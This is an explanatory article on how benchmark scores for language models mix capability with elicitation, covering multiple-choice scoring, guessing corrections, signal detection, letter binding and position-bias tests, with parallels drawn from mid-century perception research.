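# Separating what an AI model can do from how it was made to answer

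## What a test score measures, and how it can mislead

AI developers, researchers and governments test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by giving them questions or tasks and scoring the replies. A fixed set of questions with an agreed way of scoring is called a benchmark. People usually read the score as a measure of capability, meaning what the model can do when asked in a stated way. But the score also depends on elicitation, which is everything an evaluator does to get a model to show an ability, from the wording of the prompt to the number of attempts. A model may score low because it lacks the ability or because the test did not bring it out, and a high score may be partly due to luck or hints in the questions. A 2026 dispute over how well chatbots judge medical urgency was partly about whether the scores reflected the models' ability or the way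 they were tested.

Suppose an evaluator asks a model how much flour a recipe needs for six people if it needs 300 grams for four. The evaluator gives four options (A: 400 grams, B: 450, C: 500, D: 600) and the instruction "reply with one letter". The model replies "C", which is wrong. The evaluator then removes the options and lets the same model write a sentence. It replies that six people is one and a half times four, so the recipe needs 450 grams, which is right. An evaluator would report that the model cannot scale a recipe after running only the first version, but that it can after running only the second.

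### From question to score

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, each a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model takes in all the text so far and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. Software picks one (the most probable, or a random draw weighted by the probabilities), adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply of *n* tokens is therefore a product:

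P(reply | question) = p(t₁ | question) × p(t₂ | question, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | question, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

So whatever the model has already written becomes part of the input for the next token. In the written version of the flour question, the words "one and a half times four" were on the page before the model had to produce a number. Under the one-letter instruction the model had to do the sum, and match the result to a letter, in the computation behind a single token. (Many current models write out a stretch of working before the visible reply, which gives that room back. An evaluator who switches the working off or caps its length takes it away again.)

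Evaluators commonly score multiple-choice benchmarks in one of two ways. In the first, the model writes a reply, and a program searches it for a letter to compare with the answer key. In the second, the program reads the probabilities that the model gives to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token, and records the most probable letter without having the model write a reply. Suppose the model gives 0.70 to "The", 0.08 to "C", 0.06 to "B" and less to the other letters. The program records "C", although the model would most probably have begun a sentence if it had been allowed to write. With either method, the score is the share of questions on which the recorded letter matches the key. Guessing uniformly at random among *k* options gives an expected score of 1/*k*, the chance level, which is 25% with four options.

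The model processes the question, forms an answer and expresses it in a format the test permits. A program or a person then extracts the answer from the reply and grades it. The output channel is everything between the processing and the recorded score.

A masked ability is one that the model has but the score does not show. An ability can be masked at any step between the question and the score. The model may reach its output limit before it finishes the calculation. It may get the correct answer, 450 grams, but give the wrong letter. It may write "A recipe for six needs 450 grams, so B", and a program that extracts the first capital letter will record the opening "A" as its answer. If the question were about poisons instead of flour, the model might decline to answer, or the provider's filter might block the reply.

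Errors in the other direction produce a false ability, which the score suggests but the model lacks. A model that cannot do the sum will still pick B one time in four by luck. If the evaluator had offered 3 grams, 450 grams, 9 kilograms and 40 kilograms, the model could have chosen correctly with only a rough idea of what recipes look like. The model may also have seen this question and its answer in its training data. A lenient grader may accept "somewhere between 400 and 500 grams".

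Some arithmetic shows why one score cannot separate these cases. Suppose, as a simplification, that for each question a model either has the ability to answer or lacks it. Let *a* be the share of questions it has the ability to answer, *m* the share of those that the test masks, and *f* the share of the remaining questions on which the model gets credit anyway. The expected score *s* is

s = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

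Models with different abilities can get the same test score. Suppose one model can answer 80% of the questions, but the test fails to credit a quarter of those and gives false credit for 5% of the questions the model can't answer. It scores 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 61%. A weaker model can answer only 48%, but its test credits all of those and lets it guess among four options on the rest. It scores 0.48 + 0.52 × 0.25 = 61% as well. The score alone can't separate the share of questions a model can answer (*a*), the share of those that go uncredited (*m*), and the rate of false credit on the rest (*f*). A second test helps if it changes *m* or *f* in a known direction and leaves *a* unchanged.

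### The same trouble with people

Psychologists faced this problem in the middle of the twentieth century. They flashed words at people for a few hundredths of a second and measured the recognition threshold, which is how long an exposure each person needed to name the word. Emotionally loaded words, including taboo words, often needed longer exposures than neutral ones. One explanation, called perceptual defence, was that the mind protects itself by failing to see what disturbs it. *Converging Operations for Perceptual Defense* (Natsoulas, 1965) defined it as "a relative failure of perception per se" that comes from the emotional charge of what is shown. The obvious alternative is that people saw the word clearly but did not want to say it to an experimenter.

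McCarthy's dissertation set out to show that the threat in the words raised the threshold, but it also listed other explanations that sceptics had proposed: people knew the emotional words less well, they suppressed the answer out of embarrassment or fear of censure, investigators had used the wrong statistics, or a startle response interfered.

Operationism, then a fashionable philosophy of method, made the dispute hard even to state. Verhaegh's *Psychological operationisms at Harvard* describes how the psychologist S. S. Stevens, building on the physicist Percy Bridgman, argued in 1935 that psychologists must define all their concepts by public and repeatable operations. Read strictly, this requirement equates seeing a word with passing the test for seeing it, so someone who sees the word but keeps quiet counts as not having seen it.

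In *Operationism and the Concept of Perception* (1956), Wendell Garner, Harold Hake and Charles Eriksen again distinguished perception from the responses used to measure it. According to Burns's summary in *The Many Faces of Garner Interference* (2014), they held that perception is an unobservable process between stimuli and responses, best delimited by a set of "converging operations". These are two or more experimental procedures that together let a researcher eliminate rival explanations of a result, with the aim of separating properties of perception from properties of the response.

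Responses have properties of their own, including how many the experimenter allows. A person who can tell eight shades of grey apart but has only two buttons can convey at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit of information per trial, while eight buttons would allow log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Anyone who judges by the button presses will underrate the person's eyesight. Eriksen and Hake had earlier studied how judgments depend on the number of stimulus and response categories, in a 1954 report for the US Air Force listed by The Online Books Page. Garner, Hake and Eriksen also considered how easily responses can be told apart. Someone who reads out "B", "D" and "P" over a bad telephone line may perceive every letter correctly, yet the listener may write down many of them wrong. People also hold some responses back, as they may with taboo words. AI evaluators face the same three issues in the number of answer options,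 the similarity of those options and their labels, and refusals.

A second experiment can test whether people have trouble seeing taboo words or just dislike saying them. The experimenter tells people to say a neutral word when they see a taboo one, and a taboo word when they see a neutral one. If people have trouble seeing taboo words, those words will still need longer exposures. If they just dislike saying them, the neutral words will need longer exposures instead, because people now have to say a taboo word in response.

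Bootzin and Natsoulas, in *Evidence for perceptual defense uncontaminated by response bias*, flashed a word and made people choose between two possible answers. Both answers were anxiety-arousing if the flashed word was, and both were neutral if it was neutral. A general reluctance to give anxiety-arousing answers therefore could not make people favour the wrong word. With exposures of 0.03 seconds, people still recognised the anxiety-arousing words less accurately than the neutral ones. This is decent evidence that reluctance was not the only cause of lower accuracy on anxiety-arousing words, but it does not establish perceptual defence. With only two choices, accuracy also depends on how alike the two words look, so the experimenter has to match the pairs for visual similarity too.

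Natsoulas reviewed the recent experiments and judged them mainly by whether they could eliminate response bias, the hypothesis that people lean away from emotional answers whatever they see. He then added another explanation, a "stimulus-effect" hypothesis adapted from Blum, under which the differences in accuracy would also not count as differences in perception. Every experiment in the review still needed converging operations to eliminate that hypothesis. Nine years after Garner, Hake and Eriksen, psychologists had learned to test the first alternative explanation but had found a second. Similarly, an evaluator who rules out refusals as the cause of a model's low score still has other explanations to test.

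### What a change of procedure can and cannot show

Even a simple hearing test can give different results depending on how the listener is told to answer. Eriksen's encyclopedia article *Unconscious Perception* describes a listener who must say "yes" on hearing a faint tone. The listener says "yes" more often when warned not to miss any tones, and less often when warned against false reports. The measured threshold therefore changes even though the listener's hearing has not. One remedy is to play the tone in one of four marked intervals and make the listener pick one, so that they can't cautiously say "no". Eriksen reports that this forced-choice method gives lower and more stable thresholds.

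Psychologists adopted forced choice, or multiple choice, to keep differences in people's willingness to answer from affecting the results. It does that well when the alternatives are four identical stretches of time. But the options in an AI benchmark have content, so they can hint at the answer or resemble each other so closely that the model picks the wrong one. A model may also handle letters worse than sentences. Changing the procedure removes one possible explanation for a score but can introduce others.

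Eriksen also describes a mistake in comparing two measures. Some experimenters recorded the electrical response of people's skin alongside their spoken answers. On trials where the spoken answer was wrong, the skin response was right more often than chance, which the experimenters interpreted as perception without awareness. Eriksen's explanation is that the two measures go wrong for different reasons. Suppose there are two possible answers, and speech is right 80% of the time and the skin response 60%. If their errors are independent, the skin response will be right on 60% of the trials where speech was wrong, even though it is the worse measure overall. The same problem arises when an evaluator takes the questions a model got wrong, asks them again in a new format and finds that the model now gets some right. Some of that improvement would appear even if the new format were no better than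 the old one. A fair comparison uses both formats on all the questions.

Researchers who study infants have to guard against the opposite error, crediting an ability too readily. Infants cannot report what they see, so experimenters show them one thing until they lose interest, then show another and check whether they look longer. Bertenthal and Longo (2002) point out that an indeterminate number of factors could explain a longer look, and that strictly the result shows only whether the infant can tell the two things apart. An infant who looks longer when three dots replace two might have a sense of number, or might only be responding to the extra ink. Proffitt and Bertenthal (1990), in *Converging operations revisited*, recommend converging operations here too, to limit the alternative explanations for a behaviour.

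The linguist Noam Chomsky drew a related distinction in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) between competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, the use of that knowledge in actual situations, where limited memory, distraction and slips interfere. A speaker who loses track of a sentence with four nested clauses may still know the grammar well. The distinction is useful for AI models but easy to abuse, because someone can attribute any failure to performance. Anyone who claims that a model has an ability it failed to show on a test therefore needs to specify another procedure that reveals it.

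Comparing several measures also makes sense only if the ability is something more than a score. In *Operationism again*, Green argues this against psychologists who thought that using several operations had rescued operationism. If the measuring procedure defines the concept, then length by ruler and length by radar are two different concepts, and several measures have nothing to converge on. Green compares their agreement to a person's temperature and waist measurement both happening to be 37. Green agrees that experimenters should take several measures, but objects to treating the measures as the definition. In the flour example, a strict operationist would have to say that the model has one ability with letters and another with sentences, and that the two results do not conflict, but most people who read a benchmark score want to know whether the model can scale a recipe.

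## Allowing for the number of answer options

A model that cannot scale a recipe still guesses the right letter a quarter of the time from four options, and a tenth of the time from ten. A score of 70% therefore shows less ability on a four-option test than on a ten-option test, and an evaluator has to allow for the difference before comparing scores. The two methods in use make different assumptions about how partial knowledge affects a model's answers, and their results can differ widely.

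### The correction for guessing

The formula for an expected score, s = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f, becomes simpler if the test masks nothing (*m* = 0) and the model guesses uniformly at random whenever it doesn't know the answer (*f* = 1/*k*):

s = a + (1 − a)/k

Solving for *a*, the share of questions the model can answer, gives the correction for guessing:

a = (s − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

A score at chance level corrects to 0%, and a perfect score to 100%. A score of 70% on four options corrects to (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75 = 60%. A model that can answer 60% of the questions and picks at random on the rest would score 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 64% on ten options, so the extra options alone lower its raw score by six percentage points.

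The correction amounts to giving one mark for each right answer and deducting 1/(*k* − 1) for each wrong one. Evaluators can therefore apply it question by question when the number of options varies. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, does this. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test about industrial machines, uses the correction to put different question formats on one scale. In one format, the model marks each of several statements true or false, so random answers earn half the marks on average. A raw score of 0.5 in that format shows no ability, although it would be well above chance on four-option questions.

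The correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or has no idea. A model that can always rule out two of the four options and guesses between the other two scores 50%, which corrects to 33%. A model that knows a third of the answers and guesses the rest would get the same corrected score, but the first model has only partial knowledge of every question.

### When the model half-knows the answer

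Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks like hearing a faint tone, treats knowledge as a matter of degree. It assumes that each option produces some evidence in its favour. The evidence for a wrong option follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The evidence for the right option has the same spread but a higher mean, d′ ("d-prime"). The model picks the option with the most evidence. The value of d′ measures the model's sensitivity, which is how well it tells right options from wrong ones.

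If the right option has evidence *x*, it wins when all *k* − 1 wrong options fall below *x*. That happens with probability Φ(x)^(k−1), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. Averaging over the possible values of *x*, with φ for the normal density, gives the accuracy:

P(correct) = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(k−1) dx

When d′ = 0, this equals 1/*k*. The integral has no simple solution for most *k*, so psychologists have long looked up the values in tables. *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice* (Hacker and Ratcliff, 1979) corrected errors in the table then in use, and *Probability of Being Correct with 1 of M Orthogonal Signals* (Green and Dai, 1991) gave almost exactly the same values. Software now does the calculation, for example the function described in R Documentation's *d' for m-alternative Forced-choice*. The calculation assumes that the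 evidence for each option is independent of the evidence for the others.

A model with d′ = 1 picks the right answer about 76% of the time with two options, 55% with four and 34% with ten. The correction for guessing turns these scores into 52%, 40% and 27%. An evaluator who moved from two options to ten and relied on the correction would report that the model's ability had halved, even though its sensitivity had not changed.

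Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, used the formula on four-option trivia questions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct got 97.5% right, which gives a d′ of 3.31, and the base version of the model, without instruction training, got 80.4%, which gives 1.91. When accuracy is close to 100%, small differences in accuracy become large differences in d′. For example, a third model got 94.5% right and had a d′ of 2.85. Cacioli also found that the probabilities the models gave to their right answers and to their wrong answers had unequal spreads in all 42 conditions tested. The formula assumes equal spreads, so a d′ calculated this way is an approximation.

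### Testing which model fits

An evaluator can ask the same questions with different numbers of options. If the corrected score stays level as *k* grows, all-or-nothing knowledge is a fair description. If the corrected score falls but d′ stays level, signal detection fits better. With a single *k*, the evaluator can instead have the model rank the options and check how often its second choice is right when its first is wrong. With four options, this should be a third of the time under all-or-nothing knowledge and about 55% of the time under signal detection with d′ = 1.

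*LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) has suitable data for the first test. It gave seven models the same 385 law-exam questions with 4, 8, 16 and 32 options. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69%, 52%, 45% and 36%. Based on its four-option score, all-or-nothing knowledge predicts 63%, 61% and 59% for the longer lists, which is far too high. A constant d′ of about 1.44 predicts 53%, 40% and 29%. GPT-4o scored 54%, 36%, 23% and 22%. For the longer lists, all-or-nothing knowledge predicts 46%, 42% and 40%, and a constant d′ predicts 37%, 25% and 16%.

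Signal detection is clearly closer, though it predicts too steep a fall at 32 options. One likely reason is that the options are not independent. Each question has five legal statements, and each option names a combination of them, so 32 options cover every possible combination. A model that misjudges one statement will always find its mistaken combination among 32 options, but only about one time in ten among four. When that combination is missing, the model has a hint that something is wrong.

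To show how the number of answer options affects accuracy, a test has to use the same questions with each number of options. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) compared eight models on law questions and found all of them less accurate in the 32-option group than in the four-option group. But the groups contained different questions, so the 32-option questions may have been harder.

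In *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, Lee and Son (2026) asked models to find the one misspelt or wrongly spaced Korean sentence in a list of 4 to 100. They used the same 30 faulty sentences throughout and drew the correct ones afresh in each of 1,000 trials. The table gives results for the harder of their two sets of correct sentences. Its last two columns show the results of applying the two formulas above to each model's four-option score.

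| Model | 4 options | 100 options | 100 options, if all-or-nothing | 100 options, if d′ is constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 86% | 98% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 72% | 96% | 76% |
| HyperCLOVA X Think | 93% | 21% | 90% | 56% |
| A.X 4.0 | 89% | 57% | 85% | 46% |
| EXAONE 4.0 | 81% | 14% | 75% | 31% |

A constant d′ predicts the two Gemini scores well and the other three badly. HyperCLOVA X and EXAONE did much worse than either formula predicts. Both chose most of their answers from the first 20 sentences on the list, a position bias that neither formula allows for. A.X 4.0 scored below HyperCLOVA X with four options but far above it with 100, so no correction based on *k* alone could have predicted the 100-option ranking from the four-option ranking.

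Longer lists also make longer prompts. Lee and Son tested the effect of length by padding the prompts with irrelevant text. With 100 options, accuracy for the Gemini models and A.X 4.0 varied by less than 14 points between kinds of padding, but HyperCLOVA X's varied by as much as 47 points. Prompt length was probably a minor cause for the Gemini models and A.X 4.0, but it is harder to dismiss for HyperCLOVA X.

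The assumption that knowledge is all-or-nothing may be more accurate when a model can work out the answer and then look for it among the options. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) compared 5 and 11 options on school mathematics problems and found no significant difference for GPT-4o or the Llama models. On bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles, the difference was significant for every model.

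### What more options have added

The best-known increase in *k* came in 2024. MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, no longer separated the leading models well. Wang and colleagues released MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, lowering the chance level from 25% to 10%. They also added questions that need more reasoning, so a model's lower score on MMLU-Pro does not isolate the effect of the extra options.

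MMLU-Pro did not stay hard for long. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, found that Gemini 3.8 Flash got 90% on MMLU-Pro questions when answering directly. They propose answer pooling to make old questions harder. An evaluator takes several questions about the same passage or topic, merges all their options into one list and asks the model to match each question with its answer. Five four-option questions make a list of 20. On questions about long passages, pooling lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's score from 96% to 92% and that of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B from 70% to 47%.

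Eltahir and colleagues describe this loss as credit that the original format gave for eliminating options. Part of the loss comes from fewer lucky guesses. If every answer were either reliably right or a random guess, going from four options to twenty would lower Qwen2.5-7B's score from 70% to about 62%. A control experiment suggests that plausible wrong options account for the other 15 points or so. When the researchers kept the list at the same length but replaced the wrong options with correct answers to unrelated questions, every text model scored at least as well as on the original questions.

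The same is true of image classification. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, asked GPT-4o to name the object in 625 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. It scored 99.6% when the three wrong options were random categories, and 90.7% when they were categories that another classifier tends to confuse with the right one. With all 1,000 categories as options, it scored 74.7%. The correction for guessing uses the same chance level, 25%, for the first two tests, although the second is harder.

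Very long lists of options can also hide an ability. In *You May Speak Freely*, Lawrence, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested models on collections with 100 to 1,486 categories. Qwen2.5-VL-7B identified 39% of birds when the prompt listed all 200 species, and 60% when it first answered freely and then matched its own answer to the list. Guessing among 200 options would score 0.5%, so luck explains almost none of either result, but the 39% score still understates what the model can recognise.

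Training can make a model better at questions with a particular number of options. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning on questions with 2 to 10 options. The models did best, relative to the difficulty of each test, when the test questions had as many options as the training questions.

### How many options to write, and whether to penalise guesses

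Specialists in educational testing care more about the quality of distractors (the wrong options) than their number. In a 2002 review of guidelines for writing questions, Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez advised writing as many effective options as possible, but said three are usually enough. Question writers often run out of convincing wrong answers after two or three. In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) urge AI evaluators to adopt such guidelines. Under them, distractors should be truly wrong, give no clues to the answer and be hard to rule out.

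Weak distractors also make the correction for guessing too small. If a model can dismiss seven of ten options as absurd and guesses among the other three, it scores 33% on average, and the correction with *k* = 10 leaves 26%, which looks like knowledge. An evaluator can check for this by counting how often models choose each distractor. *MORABLES* (2025), a test about the morals of fables, cut its options from eight to five by dropping distractors that the model had never chosen. GPT-4o's accuracy rose only from 71.7% to 73.1%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 63.1% to 63.9%.

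Another approach is to discourage guessing. Balepur and colleagues describe negative marking, in which the model may decline to answer and loses marks for a wrong answer. They also describe asking the model to give a probability for each option, or to eliminate options until it is unsure. Exam boards rarely use such methods on people, partly because they cause anxiety, but Balepur and colleagues do not see that as a reason to avoid using them on models.

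If a wrong answer loses *c* marks and a right one gains 1, answering raises the model's expected score when its chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c). With four options and a penalty of 1/3, the threshold is 25%, so a blind guess gains nothing on average, but a model that can rule out one option should still guess. A penalty of 1 raises the threshold to 50%. The evaluator must state the penalty in the prompt so that the model can take it into account. The score then depends on how well the model judges its own certainty as well as on what it knows.

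### Short scales

As with the buttons for shades of grey, a choice among *k* options carries at most log₂ *k* bits of information, or about 3.3 bits for ten options, and mistakes reduce this. If errors fall evenly on the wrong options, each answer from a model with d′ = 1 carries about 0.21 bits about which option is right when there are two options, 0.30 when there are four and 0.31 when there are ten. At this d′, going beyond four options adds almost no information.

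The limit matters most when the options are steps on a scale. A model that puts the chance of rain at 55% on Monday and 95% on Tuesday will answer "rain" for both days if it can only say "rain" or "no rain". Short scales can also exaggerate disagreement, because two judges who differ slightly about a case near a boundary can give different answers. An evaluator can check for lost detail by asking for every judgement on both the short scale and a longer one. If the longer ratings correctly order cases that got the same short answer, the model can make finer distinctions than the short scale allowed it to report.

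### Two options and scores near 50%

Chance variation is a particular problem on two-option tests. The standard error of a score *p* on *n* independent questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is largest at 50%, the expected score of a model that guesses between two options. The correction for guessing doubles this error, because it divides by 1 − 1/2. A model that knows 5% of the answers and guesses the rest should score 52.5% with two options, and an evaluator needs about 1,600 questions for that score to be two standard errors above chance. With ten options, the same model should score 14.5%, and about 180 questions are enough.

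*MHGraphBench* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 1,200 two-option questions on whether a medical database links a drug to a disease. GPT-5.2 scored 50.2% and GPT-4.1 scored 57.6%. The 95% margin of error is about 2.8 points either way, so GPT-4.1 was clearly above chance. GPT-5.2's score is consistent with pure guessing, but also with knowing up to 6% of the answers and guessing the rest. If all 15 models had been guessing independently, there would have been about an even chance that at least one scored more than 2.8 points from 50%.

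A model can also score near 50% on yes-or-no questions because it nearly always gives the same answer, even though it can tell the cases apart. Suppose it says "yes" to 16% of true statements and 2.3% of false ones. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 57%, but its sensitivity is d′ = z(0.16) − z(0.023) ≈ 1, where *z* converts a proportion to its position on the normal curve. With the same sensitivity and no bias towards "no", its accuracy would be 69%. Evaluators should therefore report the rates of "yes" answers to true and false statements separately.

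They can also test whether this separation of sensitivity from bias holds for the model they are studying. *Represented but misread* (2026) had models judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. It reversed the order of the two answers and told the models that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from AI. If signal detection theory describes the judgements, such changes should shift the bias but not the sensitivity.

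Asking the same question repeatedly helps to identify lucky answers. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates that a model guessing afresh among five options has about a one in ten million chance of being right ten times out of ten. This works only if the guesses are independent. A model set to give its most probable reply will repeat a lucky guess every time, so the repeats add no evidence.

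## Checking that the model can tell the options apart and name its choice

Both the correction for guessing and d′ treat the recorded letter as the model's choice of answer. That is safe only if the model can tell the options apart, can match its answer to the right letter and does not favour a letter regardless of the option it labels. In the flour question, a model might reply "C" because its estimate is too rough to tell C's 455 grams from the correct 450 grams. It might also work out 450 grams but give the wrong letter, or favour C on any question it finds hard. The score is the same in each case, but the evaluator needs a different check to find each cause.

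### Options that are too alike

Neighbouring steps on a scale, such as four and five stars for a product review, are hard to tell apart. An evaluator can score such answers twice, once for exact matches with the answer key and once for answers within one step of it. On a five-step scale with the right answers spread evenly, random guessing gets 20% exactly right and 52% within one step. A model that gets 45% exactly right and 95% within one step is rating the reviews about right, but it either cannot separate neighbouring steps or draws the boundaries between them differently from the people who wrote the key.

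Changing the order of the options also helps, because order can decide which option a model picks when two look almost equally good. *More Choices, Fewer Decisions* (2026) gave models the same questions with the options in two random orders. When the options formed a scale, the models chose the same one in both orders only 58% to 78% of the time, compared with at least 95.6% for unordered categories. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this problem. It moved by less than one point, since gains and losses can cancel and some answers moved between two wrong options.

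### From an answer to its letter

A model that can identify the right answer must still link it to a letter, a step researchers call letter binding. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) traced this step inside two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to identify the winning option. Then they shuffled the letters but left the option texts in place. Just after the last option, the probes could still find the position of the winning text but not its new letter. The letter became readable only near the point where the model gives its answer. The models apparently choose the content first and attach the letter later, so a model can choose the right content and still give the wrong letter.

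*Steerable by Design* (2026) describes this failure in early versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, which ignored the instruction to reply with one letter and wrote paragraphs that contained the right answer. The model's developers added training examples that list several lettered sentences and ask for the letter of one of them. The same exercise makes a good test. For the flour question, the evaluator lists the four options and asks which letter is beside 450 grams. If a model often gets this wrong, its letter scores are weak evidence of whether it can scale a recipe.

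Binding can also fail because of how software splits the prompt into tokens. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, tested seven models on questions about images. They laid out the same options in 48 ways, varying the punctuation and whether the labels were capital letters, small letters, numbers or Roman numerals. In some layouts, the software fuses a bracket and a letter into one token, "(A", so the plain "A" the model must answer with never appears among the options. Four of the models were less accurate with these layouts. On one benchmark, changing the layout moved LLaVA-OV from second-lowest place to the top, a difference of nearly 50 percentage points. The researchers had rotated the options through every position, so a position preference does not explain the jump. Newer models varied less. On another benchmark,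 GPT-5.2-mini scored between 67.6% and 71.8% across the 48 layouts.

### Scoring letters and scoring whole answers

Instead of comparing the probabilities of the letters (letter scoring), an evaluator can leave the letters out altogether. In full-text scoring, the prompt contains only the question, and the program calculates how probable the model finds each option's text as a continuation. Longer texts tend to get lower probabilities, so evaluators usually average the logarithms over the option's *n* tokens:

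score(option) = (1/n) × [log p(t₁ | question) + … + log p(tₙ | question, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)]

Averaging log-probabilities over tokens can change which option scores highest. Suppose "450 grams" has two tokens with probabilities 0.2 and 0.9, and "just under half a kilogram" has five tokens with probability 0.5 each. The first text is more probable as a whole (0.18 against 0.03), but the second has the higher average log-probability per token (−0.69 against −0.86).

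Full-text scoring removes any preference for a letter or a position, because the prompt doesn't include the list of options. But without the list, the model can't compare the options, and an option such as "none of the above" has no meaning.

The effect of scoring by letter rather than by full text depends on the task. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) scored 22 models both ways on eight benchmarks. On HellaSwag, where the model has to pick the likeliest continuation of a short scene and chance is 25%, the models averaged 34.4% by letter and 70.8% by full text. Someone who saw only the letter score would conclude that the models can barely follow an everyday scene. PIQA and WinoGrande, which also involve completing a text, showed smaller gaps in the same direction (60.3% against 78.0%, and 58.1% against 65.6%). On exam-style questions the models did better by letter,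 scoring 63.6% on MMLU against 40.1% by full text. Putting up to ten solved examples in the prompt narrowed these gaps but did not close them.

Lee and colleagues then trained a classifier to choose the format for each question, using labels that recorded which format had worked better for the model on training questions. Compared with using each benchmark's better format for every question, the classifier's choices gained 5.7 points on HellaSwag, 7.0 on WinoGrande and 7.4 on PIQA, and lost 1.2 on MMLU. Labels based on human judgement of the wording lowered most scores, including a drop of 17 points on the science benchmark OpenBookQA.

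These gains are weak evidence of hidden ability, because the classifier's input includes the index of the right answer. The classifier can learn to pick whichever format makes the model more likely to choose that answer. This seems to have happened on WinoGrande, which has two options per question. Qwen3 0.6B rose from 53% to 81% there, ten points above the much larger Qwen3 8B. The gaps between the two formats are more trustworthy because they do not depend on the classifier.

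When letter and full-text scoring disagree, the evaluator should report both scores and the share of questions on which they select different options. Two formats can get the same score and still choose different options. If each scores 60%, both could be right on as few as 20% of the questions.

In chat models, the most probable first letter can also differ from the answer the model writes. *Look at the Text* (2024) describes first-token scoring as the traditional measure and questions its reliability for models that write fuller replies. The written answer is usually the safer one to use. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that written answers change less when the options are reordered.

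### The permutation test

To find out whether a model is choosing a letter or an answer, the evaluator can move the answers to different letters:

1. Write each question in as many orders as it has options, moving every option along one place each time. Each option then stands beside each letter once.
2. Ask each version in a separate conversation. Ask one of them several times, to see how often the answer changes when nothing has moved.
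3. Record both the letter and the content of every answer.
4. Count the questions on which the model picked the same content in every order, and those on which it picked the same letter in every order.
5. Compare the counts with chance. With four options and random picks, the content stays the same on 4 × (1/4)⁴ = 1.6% of questions, and so does the letter.

The table shows invented answers from three models to the flour question.

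| Grams at A, B, C, D | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400, 450, 500, 600 | B (450) | B (450) | C (500) |
| 450, 500, 600, 400 | B (500) | A (450) | B (500) |
| 500, 600, 400, 450 | B (600) | D (450) | A (500) |
| 600, 400, 450, 500 | B (400) | C (450) | D (500) |

Model 1 picks B every time, so it is right only when B is 450. In the first order alone, it looks as good as Model 2, which picks 450 wherever it appears. Model 3 also picks the same answer wherever it appears, but that answer is wrong. It probably miscalculated, and a new format is unlikely to help.

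One question proves little, so suppose another model answers 100 questions in all four orders. It chooses the same content every time on 62 questions, the letter B every time on 21, and follows neither pattern on 17. A model guessing at random would, on average, produce each of the first two patterns on between one and two questions, so this model has real preferences on most questions and a strong lean towards B on some others. It would get all 21 of the questions where it kept choosing B right if the correct answer were always at B, and all of them wrong if it never were.

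On the 62 steady questions, each letter comes up equally often by design, so any imbalance must come from the other 38. *Bits or permutations?* shows that the spread in letter choices over all questions exactly equals the share of questions on which the answer changes, times the spread among those questions. If the model picks B 66% of the time on the 38 questions and each other letter 11% of the time, the gap between B and each other letter is 55 points on those questions and 0.38 × 55 ≈ 21 points overall.

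A model that seldom changes its answer will therefore show little imbalance, even if it strongly favors one position whenever it is unsure. *Bits or permutations?* also cites a test of four commercial models by Tamba, who could detect position bias statistically only when accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. If accuracy is above that range, an evaluator needs harder questions before concluding that a model has no position bias.

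A model that often answers B may favor the letter or the second position, and rotating the options doesn't show which. *PageRecall* (2026), a test of answering questions from scientific literature, has the same ambiguity. Its system answered A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times. If all four letters were equally likely, counts this uneven would come up about 1.5% of the time. But D was always the last option. To separate the effects of letter and position, an evaluator can keep the options in place and shuffle the letters, or replace the letters with dashes and have the model write out its choice.

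### How strong the lean is

Early chat models strongly favored some options because of their letter or position. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models and moved the right answer to the same letter on every MMLU question. Llama-30B scored 68.2% when the answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D. GPT-3.5 Turbo ranged from 60.9% at D to 74.2% at C. Shuffling the letters while keeping the options in place hardly reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's imbalance, but removing the letters nearly eliminated it. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a preference for certain letters was a main cause of the imbalance, and that position had a smaller, less regular effect.

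A more recent experiment suggests that position is the cause. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave models the options of legal questions without the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first option about 9% of the time, whether the label was a Latin letter, a Cyrillic letter or a digit. The model had less information than Zheng and colleagues' models did, so the two results can both be right. An evaluator who needs to know the cause has to test the specific model being evaluated.

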